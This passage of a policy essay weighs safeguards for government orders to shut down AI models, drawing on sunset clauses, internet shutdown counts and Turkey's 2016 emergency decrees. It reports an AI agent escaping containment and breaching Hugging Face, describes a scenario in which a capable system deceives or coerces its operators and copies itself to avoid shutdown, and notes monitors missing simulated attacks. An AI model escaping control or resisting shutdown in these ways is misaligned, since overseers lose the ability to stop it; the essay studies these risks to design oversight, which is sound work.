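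*Chadha* strengthens the case for end dates in the United States. Once Congress has given the president a permanent power, it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to take it back from a president who wants to keep it. If the power has an end date, either house can let it expire by declining to renew it. The Supreme Court's objection in *Chadha* does not apply, because a president has already signed the end date into law.

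Legislators may renew a temporary law without examining it closely. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs in 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. It kept versions of the temporary law in force until 2000, when it passed a permanent one. The Coronavirus Act 2020 had a two-year limit and gave MPs a vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary provisions. At the first review, in September 2020, MPs had ninety minutes for debate, could only accept or reject the provisions as a whole, and voted 330 to 24 to keep them. A year later they renewed the Act without a formal count. Ministers did end several of its powers early, which they might not have done without the reviews.

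The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of 2001, is a more encouraging example in one respect. Congress gave 16 of its provisions an end date and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It kept renewing one of the others, on business records, while the government was secretly using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the practice in June 2013. When the provision next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then restored it with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020 and Congress did not restore it, though the government could still use it in investigations that had begun earlier.

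The phone records case suggests that a sunset forces a real decision only when legislators have learned something new. The AI bill is poorly designed for this, because it sets no deadline for the Secretary's reports to Congress and exempts nonpublic information submitted by companies from freedom of information laws. There are good reasons to keep a jailbreak secret, but if Congress had only the Secretary's account, it would be renewing the law much as it renewed the surveillance powers before 2013.

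The strongest argument against sunsets is that a law can lapse even when almost nobody wants it to end. A US programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists was due to expire in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator, Rand Paul, objected to passing the extension quickly in the Senate, and the programme lapsed. Two years later Congress still had not restored it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, would also issue shutdown orders under Lieu's bill. A law protecting companies that share information about cyberattacks also lapsed for about six weeks during a budget dispute in the autumn of 2025.

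An AI shutdown law would be at least as exposed to this, since a developer that disliked it would need only one friendly senator to slow its renewal. Companies might also delay spending on an off switch if they expected the requirement to expire in three years.

Congress could limit the damage from a lapse by applying the sunset only to the power to issue orders and making the duty to maintain an off switch permanent. Developers could then still stop their systems after a lapse, and the government could ask them to. The law should also specify whether existing orders continue when the power lapses. They should probably stay in force until their own expiry dates, so that a budget dispute does not free a developer to restart a dangerous model overnight.

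The drawback would still be that officials who lost the power during an incident would look for another one, as Bush did in 2001. They would probably turn to export law, which has no end date, and write another letter like Lutnick's.

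## How emergency powers have been misused

No government has held a dedicated power to shut down AI for long enough to abuse it. The closest evidence comes from the use of two older powers, to cut off internet access and to declare a state of emergency.

### Counting internet shutdowns

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report from the digital rights group Access Now, recorded at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest total since the count began in 2016. Myanmar had 95, India 65 and Pakistan 20.

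| What was happening at the time | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Six of the election shutdowns also coincided with protests. Most of the remaining shutdowns had other triggers, such as religious holidays and communal violence.

Access Now counts a disruption only if it was deliberate, lasted more than an hour and has an identifiable cause. It checks traffic measurements against official orders, news reports and first-hand accounts. In 2025 Iraq cut the internet nationwide 36 times to stop exam cheating, and another 16 times in its Kurdistan region alone. Because Access Now counts decisions rather than individual outages, it recorded all of these as six shutdowns, one for each exam period. It counts a long-running block on a platform such as Facebook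 once for each calendar year it lasts.

Shutdown counts vary widely. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, while Access Now lists 11, probably because the Internet Society counts each cut separately. The two organisations also disagree about the cause of some outages. Cameroon lost much of its internet access in October 2025, while officials were still counting votes, and operators blamed a fault at an undersea cable's landing point. Access Now counted this as a shutdown because service returned quickly enough to suggest tampering, but the Internet Society treats the cause as disputed.

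Neither count is limited to misuse. Access Now's total includes Russian missile strikes on Ukraine's power supply, attacks by hackers, and Lithuania's block on two Russian social networks under EU sanctions. It also includes Thailand's attempts to stop online fraud by cutting electricity, phone lines and internet access to people just across the border in Myanmar. Thailand's aim was legitimate, but the fraud centres switched to satellite internet and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a mark-up.

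Countries that disclose their shutdowns also look worse than those that hide them. Indian authorities must publish their orders, so researchers can find them, while hundreds of local shutdowns in Myanmar have probably gone unrecorded.

Governments may copy one another's shutdowns. The Internet Society found that countries with no earlier shutdown in its records had a 9.5% chance of a first one in a year after a bordering country had a shutdown, and about a 1% chance otherwise. Neighbours often share wars and political crises, so imitation may explain only part of the difference. Indonesia and Malaysia both blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026, but they were reacting to the same scandal, so neither was necessarily copying the other.

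### Stated reasons and actual timing

The UN human rights office's *Internet shutdowns* (2022) compares the reasons governments gave for shutdowns with what was happening at the time. It uses a coalition's records of 931 shutdowns in 74 countries from 2016 to 2021. Governments cited public safety for 189 of them, national security for 150, and hate speech, disinformation or other harmful content for 132. The official reason was unknown in 228 cases, and nobody could identify the authority responsible in 138. Almost half of the shutdowns took place during protests or political crises, and shutdowns affected at least 52 elections.

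The timing does not prove that the reasons were false. Demonstrations can turn violent, and a government that cuts the internet during a riot will naturally cite public safety. But many of the shutdowns preceded a spike in violence, which suggests that they did not achieve their stated purpose. Governments were also reluctant to defend the shutdowns. Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only 33% of the protest shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio recorded for 2025.

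In March 2025, Papua New Guinea blocked Facebook for two days under a national security law, citing misinformation and pornography. The block coincided with the Prime Minister's scheduled court appearance in a corruption case.

Officials can misuse a power without lying about their purpose. When they shut down the internet during exams, they usually do want to stop cheating, but they also cut off hospitals and businesses. In July 2025, in the middle of a civil war, Sudan shut down mobile internet nationwide for part of its exam period.

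### What the cross-country studies found

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. It measured erosion with ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that scores how democratic countries are.

A 75% increase can still leave the risk low. If 4 in every 100 democracies began to erode in an ordinary year (an invented figure), 7 in 100 would do so in a year with an emergency. The estimate also depends on the researchers' choices. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), reported 59% for the same number of democracies over the same years.

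It is harder to tell whether emergencies cause democratic decline. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts has a good reason to declare an emergency, and an insurgency or economic collapse could produce both the emergency and the decline. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged in 2019 that emergencies may be a symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that makes it worse.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, avoided part of this problem by studying natural disasters, because leaders don't cause events such as earthquakes. They scored constitutions on six questions. Three covered how hard it is to declare an emergency, including who can declare one, who must agree and which events justify it. The other three covered the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, or seizing property and censoring the media. They then compared up to 1,511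 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, controlling for the number of people each disaster affected, national income and the type of government.

More people died in disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even though such powers are meant to reduce deaths. Human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare, especially after severe disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation for the higher death tolls is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

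The method deals with only half of the problem, because countries do not choose their constitutions at random, and those that give a president sweeping emergency powers may also have weaker building standards or worse hospitals. Two earlier studies of emergency clauses and repression reached conflicting conclusions.

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13%, unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Surprisingly, governments that needed the approval of a second chamber of parliament also did so more often than those that didn't, perhaps because a stricter procedure gives a government more rules to break.

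A count of declared emergencies also misses governments that use such powers without declaring one. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a series of presidential orders in India that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

### Turkey after July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of Turkey's army tried to seize power. The plotters bombed parliament, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied involvement. On 20 July it declared a three-month state of emergency, which parliament approved the next day. Few people doubted that the emergency was real, and the European Court of Human Rights later accepted that it was.

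Turkey's 2016 emergency declaration allowed the cabinet, under President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to issue decrees with the force of law on matters the emergency required. Two checks on these decrees soon failed. Parliament had 30 days to vote on each decree but did not reach most of them until early 2018. Although the constitution barred direct challenges to emergency decrees in the Constitutional Court, the court had ruled in 1991 that it could check whether a decree really concerned the emergency. It abandoned that practice in October 2016.

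Turkey's cabinet issued more than thirty emergency decrees in the two years after the 2016 coup attempt. It dismissed over 125,000 public employees by publishing lists of their names, without giving individual reasons. One decree, in July 2016, closed 131 media organisations, including 45 newspapers. The government set up a commission in January 2017 to review the dismissals and closures. When the commission finished six years later, it had accepted about 18,000 of some 127,000 applications.

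Some decrees had no connection with the coup attempt. One banned television dating shows, and another changed the rules on winter tyres. Others targeted opponents who had nothing to do with Gülen. From September 2016 the government could replace mayors accused of terrorism offences with its own appointees. By 2018 it had taken over more than 90 of the 102 municipalities that the main pro-Kurdish party had won.

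The government renewed the emergency seven times. While it was in force, voters narrowly approved a constitution that concentrated executive power in the presidency, and then re-elected Erdoğan. The emergency ended on 18 July 2018, but parliament had already turned the decrees into ordinary statutes, so the rule on mayors stayed in force. A week later parliament gave provincial governors a permanent power to keep people out of an area for up to 15 days. It also let ministries keep dismissing staff, and police keep holding some terrorism suspects for up to 12 days, for another three years, and it extended those two powers again in 2021.

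In August 2016, a Turkish emergency decree amended the electronic communications law so that the government can order network operators to act immediately, for reasons such as national security, and ask a judge to approve the order within 24 hours. Parliament made this change permanent that November. Rosson and Anthonio counted five internet shutdowns in Turkey in 2025.

Turkey also shows why the statistics are hard to interpret, because its democratic decline began before the emergency. The government violently broke up protests in 2013 and blocked Twitter and YouTube in 2014. Lührmann and Rooney wrote in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy* that international observers no longer considered Turkey democratic. The emergency almost certainly accelerated the decline.

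Nine months after the 2016 coup attempt, Erdoğan's government used its emergency powers to ban dating shows. It could fairly argue that it had to act on thin evidence in the first weeks, when it did not know which officers and judges had helped the plotters, but that argument cannot justify the ban.

### Whether a power over AI would be easier to misuse

The countries that shut down the internet most often differ from those that could most easily switch off a leading AI model. Most of the leading developers are American, and Access Now's count of internet shutdowns for 2025 has only one US entry, the 14 hours in January when TikTok went offline. China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States, has few entries because its permanent censorship makes temporary cuts largely unnecessary.

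The network shutdown cases also involve governments silencing people rather than stopping dangerous software, and nobody has measured how much harm the shutdowns prevented. The record therefore cannot show how often officials would misuse or properly use a power over AI. It does show several ways such powers go wrong, though AI differs from the internet in each of these respects.

A false pretext would be harder to expose for an order against an AI model than for an internet shutdown. Anyone can check whether an internet shutdown coincides with an election, but the evidence against a model may be a jailbreak that officials and the developer both want to keep secret, and few outsiders could assess it anyway. Shutting down one chatbot would also achieve less, because protesters organise through messaging apps and the shutdown would not stop a demonstration. A government acting in bad faith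 would more likely want to punish or control the developer.

Officials could also target a critic more precisely with an AI shutdown than with a regional internet cut, which harms the government's supporters along with its opponents. Since there are only a handful of leading developers, an order can disable one company's models while most users switch to its rivals. A California judge found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic was retaliation, which shows that the motive can exist in a democracy. Individuals are exposed too, because a company that can block one dangerous user can also block one journalist. Unlike a village without a phone signal, a large developer can at least afford lawyers and attract publicity.

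Governments often stretch emergency powers to cover new purposes. Hungary declared a "state of danger" over Covid-19, replaced it in 2022 with another over the war in Ukraine, and used the second to tax the extra profits of banks and airlines. Emergency powers over AI are more exposed to this than powers over the internet, because one model may write code, explain medical results and discuss politics. A developer can offer to change what its model will say in return for permission to restore service, while an internet provider has little to offer.

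Whether a temporary order becomes permanent depends on who relies on the service. According to the Internet Society, 95.4% of the shutdowns it recorded ended within 30 days, and no nationwide shutdown had lasted more than 102 days by the end of 2025. A nationwide shutdown hurts the whole economy, which puts pressure on the government to end it. Blocks on particular services can last far longer. The median length of those still in force was more than 900 days, although this excludes the many blocks that ended quickly.

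Dependence on AI protects the industry as a whole from shutdown orders better than it protects any one company. An order against one AI model resembles a block on one service, since users can move to a competitor and stop complaining. Even a short order might have a lasting effect, because a model that has been offline for six months may be obsolete when it returns. An order against every major model, or against data centres that many businesses share, would create much stronger pressure to restore service.

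AI is probably most vulnerable to emergency orders issued in secret. Togo slowed its internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025, which researchers could track in public traffic data. No comparable monitoring network exists for AI services. If a government secretly ordered a developer to slow a model or remove an ability, customers might blame heavy demand or a bad update. OHCHR reports that governments have used licence terms, and even threats against staff and equipment, to stop telecoms companies from disclosing shutdown orders. A government could silence a few AI developers more easily than hundreds of internet providers, though the developers' engineers could still leak the order.

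### Powers that governments gave back

Many governments have used emergency powers and then given them up. Finland activated its Emergency Powers Act over Covid-19 in March 2020 and stopped using it that June, when ministers judged that ordinary law was enough. Portugal's constitution limits a state of emergency to 15 days at a time and requires parliament to authorise each renewal. Portugal let its first Covid emergency lapse in May 2020, declared another in November and let that lapse the following April.

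Canada stopped using emergency powers against the truckers' protest after nine days, but two courts have held that the government should not have used them at all. A quick end therefore does not prove that an emergency was justified. France ended a two-year state of emergency in November 2017, but only after parliament had written milder versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. Parliament made those versions permanent in 2021.

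Public resistance has ended some measures. In September 2025 Nepal banned 26 social media platforms that had not registered with the government. It lifted the ban four days later, after mass protests, and the Prime Minister resigned. More than 75 people reportedly died in the unrest. Even in India, the 65 shutdowns in 2025 were the fewest since 2017.

South Korea's parliament stopped an abuse of emergency powers within hours. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, claiming to protect the country from "anti-state forces". The military banned political activity and put the media under its control. Lawmakers climbed fences to get into the National Assembly, and all 190 who were present voted to end martial law less than three hours after the declaration. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

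Lawmakers and protesters acted in these cases because the measures affected almost everyone. An order against one AI model would rarely provoke that reaction while competing models were still available.

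## Safeguards, and the case that they slow a shutdown too much

Legislators could limit an AI shutdown power to prevent the kinds of misuse seen in internet shutdowns and states of emergency. The strongest objection is that an AI emergency may move faster than any hearing. Suppose an agent is disabling hospital equipment at two in the morning. Patients may die while officials write reasons or look for a judge. A government can compensate a company for a mistaken shutdown, but it cannot undo deaths caused by a delay.

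The objection rests on four claims:

1. An AI system can do grave harm within hours.
2. A fast enough order would stop it.
3. Legal safeguards cause much of the delay.
4. Officials must complete the safeguards before they act.

### Where the hours go

Recent events support the claim that hours matter. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and OpenAI did not notice for days, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The British government warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that an incident involving AI agents "could play out quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments plan for.

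Whether a fast order would work depends on where the system is running. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who thinks a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" but a global one almost impossible. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order. Dropping the safeguards would not help against such an agent. Speed matters most when a dangerous system is still running on machines that officials can identify.

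It is much harder to show that safeguards cause the delay. OpenAI lost time long before any official was involved. Axios reported that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI has since introduced an automated monitor that alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Such monitors still miss a lot. Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor missed the same 20 attacks in every run and caught only eight consistently.

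The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would instead require them to notify a government agency within 24 hours, so that it could coordinate containment. The shorter deadline could gain officials two weeks, far more time than they would lose by appearing before a judge.

In many legal systems, safeguards can come after an emergency order. American courts have let officials act before a hearing since at least a 1908 case about spoiled poultry. The EU's market surveillance rules let officials skip the usual prior hearing when a danger is urgent, but the officials must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review what they did.

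### The Brown University paper

The best evidence that law can slow a shutdown comes from a paper that Colgan and colleagues published at Brown University in October 2026. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), officials could not lawfully cut power to a runaway system quickly, largely because grid law does not foresee an urgent need to disconnect an industrial site over what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the system could have copied itself by then.

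The paper arranges the possible responses in order of escalation. Companies control the first steps, which are monitoring the system, cutting its network access and shutting down the model. Next, the data centre operator can shut down the site, and a court can order an unwilling operator to do so. Compulsory network cuts come after that, and disconnection from the grid comes last. Officials would need these last two steps if the developer refused to act, could not act or had lost its controls to the system, or if people could not agree quickly enough that the system was out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

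Their main example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has built on a licensed model for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on rented servers and, over several weeks, breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. The firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover the firm, because its revenue is too small, and an order to the model's developer would achieve nothing, because the developer has no control over the agent. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

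The paper partly supports the speed objection, because having to go to court first could be fatal. But officials would have to do so because no statute gives them a suitable power, so the remedy is to give them one and have a court review the order the next day. The paper does not propose a law, and it covers only American authority over sites within the United States. Its argument does not rely on a threat to civilisation, since officials facing one might quickly disregard legal obstacles. The gap in the law therefore matters most in moderately dangerous cases, when officials would still worry about acting illegally.

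A contract could provide part of the missing authority. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep a binding right to reduce it or temporarily cut it off in a citywide emergency. The institute wants to protect the electricity supply, but a city could extend the clause to AI incidents. The owner would then have agreed to such cuts before building the data centre.

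### Powers to direct AI companies

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, argued in September 2025 that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it called AI companies' voluntary commitments "imperfect and fragile". It recommended letting ministers demand information from the companies in a crisis, give them instructions and, where needed, limit who can use their models. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

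The report makes 34 proposals, including regular exercises with officials. Its author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that ministers might otherwise pull levers that are "not really attached to anything" when they need action "perhaps within hours". Shaffer Shane assumes that governments will not stop companies from widely releasing dangerous models, and so should prepare for the consequences.

This is a convincing case for an emergency power, and the demand for information may be the most useful part of it, given how long OpenAI took to notice what its own models were doing. A power to direct a company's actions is riskier than a power to suspend a model, because officials could use it to directly order a developer to change what its model says about the government. Legislators could reduce the risk by listing the permitted directions, such as closing accounts, disabling a function or suspending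 a model.

Broad powers may also discourage foreign developers from offering their models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. These figures predate any British shutdown power, so they show only that developers respond to regulation in general. Smith also complained that Parliament would have little more than a day to examine the government's clause on inspecting AI companies. Legislators who write an emergency power in a hurry are likely to leave out the limits.

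### What to settle before an emergency

Nine safeguards would address most of the failures in earlier cases. The full set is a proposal for AI shutdown orders, but each safeguard has a counterpart in some existing law or official practice.

The law should define in advance the grounds on which officials can act. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did not define any, and Rozenshtein called it "standardless". Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

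A good trigger would require serious harm that has happened or is imminent and that ordinary measures cannot stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) offers a suitable starting point, defining loss of control as a failure of human oversight that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would count any pursuit of an unintended goal. Technical thresholds could supplement the definition. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) suggests that developers announce how they will test for dangerous capabilities and which results would trigger a stronger response.

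Canada's Emergencies Act already defines the conditions for using its powers, though not for AI. Drafting such a definition takes months, but it can be done before an incident, so it doesn't delay the response. It may even save time, because officials will have less to argue about. The best objection is that a new kind of danger may not fit the definition. A general clause for unforeseen threats to life would solve this, but it would restore much of the discretion that the definition removed. Orders under that clause should therefore last only a few days.

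The government also needs to know which hospitals, emergency services and utilities depend on each large model and data centre. In the Tern case, the minister unknowingly cut off a hospital. American officials exempted hospitals from an emergency electricity order in 2026. Compiling a list of these users during an emergency could take hours, so companies should keep one up to date.

An exemption could be dangerous if the model is faulty, because the model would keep running where it could do the most harm. Hospitals would then need an earlier version or a manual procedure to fall back on. The list would also be useful to an attacker, so a central copy would need strong protection.

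### What to require with the order

Officials should choose the mildest step they reasonably expect to work in time, and give written reasons for skipping any milder one. According to Axios, a Salesforce product already lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. US procurement law has a similar rule, but Hegseth offered only an unsupported assertion in the Anthropic case. The law should therefore require a specific reason, such as "closing accounts has failed because the intruder keeps opening new ones".

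Officials can write a sentence giving their reasons in a minute or two, and they could give the order by telephone and send the reasons within the hour. The best objection to requiring reasons comes from American chemicals law, where a duty to find the least burdensome measure was one reason a regulator almost stopped using its power. Courts should therefore judge the reasons by what officials knew at the time, and should not demand a study of every alternative.

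Users should learn of the order within the hour as well. The public knew about the June order only because Anthropic announced it. India requires officials to publish orders that suspend internet access. After the model has stopped, an AI developer could post a notice naming the authority, the law, the end date and the way to challenge the order.

Notice might warn a criminal, though one who has just lost access already knows that something has happened. The risk is greater when officials slow a model or watch one account without stopping it. In those cases, a judge could let them delay the notice for a fixed period.

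### What to require while the order lasts

A judge should review the order within 24 hours. In the Pentagon case, judges took 28 days just to decide whether to suspend Anthropic's designation. Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can immediately issue an urgent warrant to intercept communications, but it lapses unless a senior judge or former judge approves it by the end of the third working day. Turkish authorities have 24 hours to ask a judge to approve an emergency network order, which shows that a short deadline is of little use without independent judges.

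American federal judges can already see classified evidence because of their office. It is harder to find technical advisers with security clearances, and lawyers who can argue for the company when it cannot see the evidence itself. A government should appoint both before an emergency.

The review need not delay the order, although it would occupy officials who are still dealing with the incident. The most serious objection is that a judge with a day to prepare will defer to the government and make a bad order look legitimate. After 24 hours, the judge should mainly ask whether the law authorises the order and whether the order affects people who have nothing to do with the danger. Neither question requires much technical knowledge. The court could examine the evidence at a fuller hearing within two weeks, with the developer's engineers present.

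Every order should expire automatically after 30 days at most. Canada's Emergencies Act sets this limit for a public order emergency, and Britain's Civil Contingencies Act sets it for emergency regulations. An expiry date does not delay the initial shutdown, and requiring the developer to give notice before restarting would reduce the risk that a harmful system comes back on because nobody renewed the order in time.

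The official who gave the order should not be able to renew it alone. Wright issued seven orders for one Michigan power station, which shows how little an expiry date achieves when one official can renew the order alone. European data protection law already sends lasting measures to a board of other countries' regulators. For AI, a small panel of judges and technical experts could decide on renewals, and would have 30 days to prepare.

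Finding experts who are independent of both the government and the developers would be difficult. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has relevant expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter. If a panel failed to meet, the law could allow one extension of three days, so that neither side would gain much from the delay.

### What to require afterwards

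The government should publish a report on the evidence, the alternatives it considered and the effects on users. Kessler defended the June order before Congress but did not produce the evaluation he cited. Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry to begin within 60 days of the end of an emergency and to report to Parliament within 360 days. Such an inquiry revealed much of what ministers knew in 2022.

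A report would not slow the order down, but publishing it could teach others how to repeat a jailbreak. Legislators should receive a confidential version first, and the public version should follow once the developer has fixed the flaw. One proposal described by Rep. Lieu's office would give a federal department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents.

The government should compensate uninvolved people whose property or services officials cut off, such as the payroll firm in the Tern case. American courts would probably give that firm nothing. Canada's Emergencies Act provides for reasonable compensation for losses caused by measures taken under it. Claims would come after the incident, so they would not delay an order directly, though the prospect of a large bill might make a minister hesitate. If a popular model went offline, its customers could lose billions of dollars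 in business. A legislature could exclude the model's ordinary customers and still pay companies that merely shared a building with it.

### Thirty days under such a law

In this version of the Tern case, the law has all nine safeguards. It is 9 p.m. on a Friday, and an intruder is using Tern's model to attack the regional electricity company through dozens of accounts opened with stolen identities.

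At hour 0 the minister phones Tern and orders it to suspend the model. A one-page order follows, with a sentence explaining why closing accounts has not worked. If Tern does not answer within fifteen minutes, the minister can order the data centre's owner to isolate Tern's servers. The hospital, the payroll firm and the newspaper stay online either way. By 10 p.m. Tern has posted a notice, so the translation service in the neighbouring country knows what has happened and whom to ask.

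At 9 p.m. on Saturday, 24 hours into the suspension, the judge finds that the law covers the order and that the attack was real. Tern says it can confirm the identity of three quarters of its customers by Monday. The judge leaves the suspension in force but tells the ministry to restore those customers' access on Monday unless it has evidence against them. If the judge had found no legal basis, the model would have been wrongly offline for a day.

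On the following Friday, day 7, the minister reports to the legislature. Canada's government must similarly put an emergency declaration before Parliament within seven sitting days, and in February 2022 the House of Commons voted 185 to 151 to confirm one. A British law could let either House end an order by a vote, but under *Chadha* neither house of the US Congress could do the same. Congress could require its own approval for an order to continue, but a week may be too short for both houses to act, so a report on day 7 and a vote before day 30 would be more realistic.

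The order lapses at 9 p.m. on day 30, a Sunday, unless the panel renews it. To get a renewal, the ministry would have to show which accounts or flaws were still dangerous and what Tern still had to do. By then, most of Tern's customers would probably have had the model back for four weeks.

| Safeguard | Existing rule or practice | When it applies | Delay before the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
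| Published trigger | Emergencies Act (Canada) | Before an incident | None |
| Protection for essential users | Emergency electricity order (US) | Before an incident | None if the list is ready |
| Mildest workable step, with reasons | Procurement law (US) | Hour 0 | None if reasons can follow |
| Notice to users | Publication of internet suspension orders (India) | Hour 1 | None |
| Review by a judge | Urgent interception warrants (UK) | Hour 24 | None |
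| Public report | Emergencies Act (Canada) | From day 7 | None |
| Automatic expiry | Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Day 30 | None |
| Separate body for renewals | Data protection law (EU) | Day 30 | None |
| Compensation for the uninvolved | Emergencies Act (Canada) | After the order | None |

None of these steps has to delay the phone call to Tern. The trigger and the list of essential users are settled before the order, while the judge, the legislature, the expiry date and the panel can only shorten or narrow it later. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act would make the Secretary of Homeland Security consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order. That could delay the order by hours if either official is asleep or on a plane. The law could let the Secretary consult them afterwards in urgent cases.

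### The delay that would remain

Safeguards that apply only after an order is issued can still delay it, because a minister who expects to face a judge the next day may wait for better evidence. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The law could reduce the delay by requiring only reasonable grounds on the first night, then proof by day 30 that the danger continues. Some hesitation would remain, which is partly desirable when an order could shut down a hospital's systems.

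Vermeer told Hall that the competitive and operational costs of shutting a system down discourage companies from using a kill switch, even where one is easy to build. An order removes part of this problem, because managers can tell customers and shareholders that they had no choice, and competitors may face the same order.

If an AI system could do its damage in minutes, no official could act in time, whatever the law required, and only an automatic response could stop it. OpenAI told Axios that it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data centre chip could be made to stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

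Such a chip would allow a very fast shutdown, but a government could stop a data centre by sending nothing, and there might be no order for a judge to review. A law that allowed the technology would have to treat withholding the message as a shutdown order and require the same written reasons and next-day hearing.
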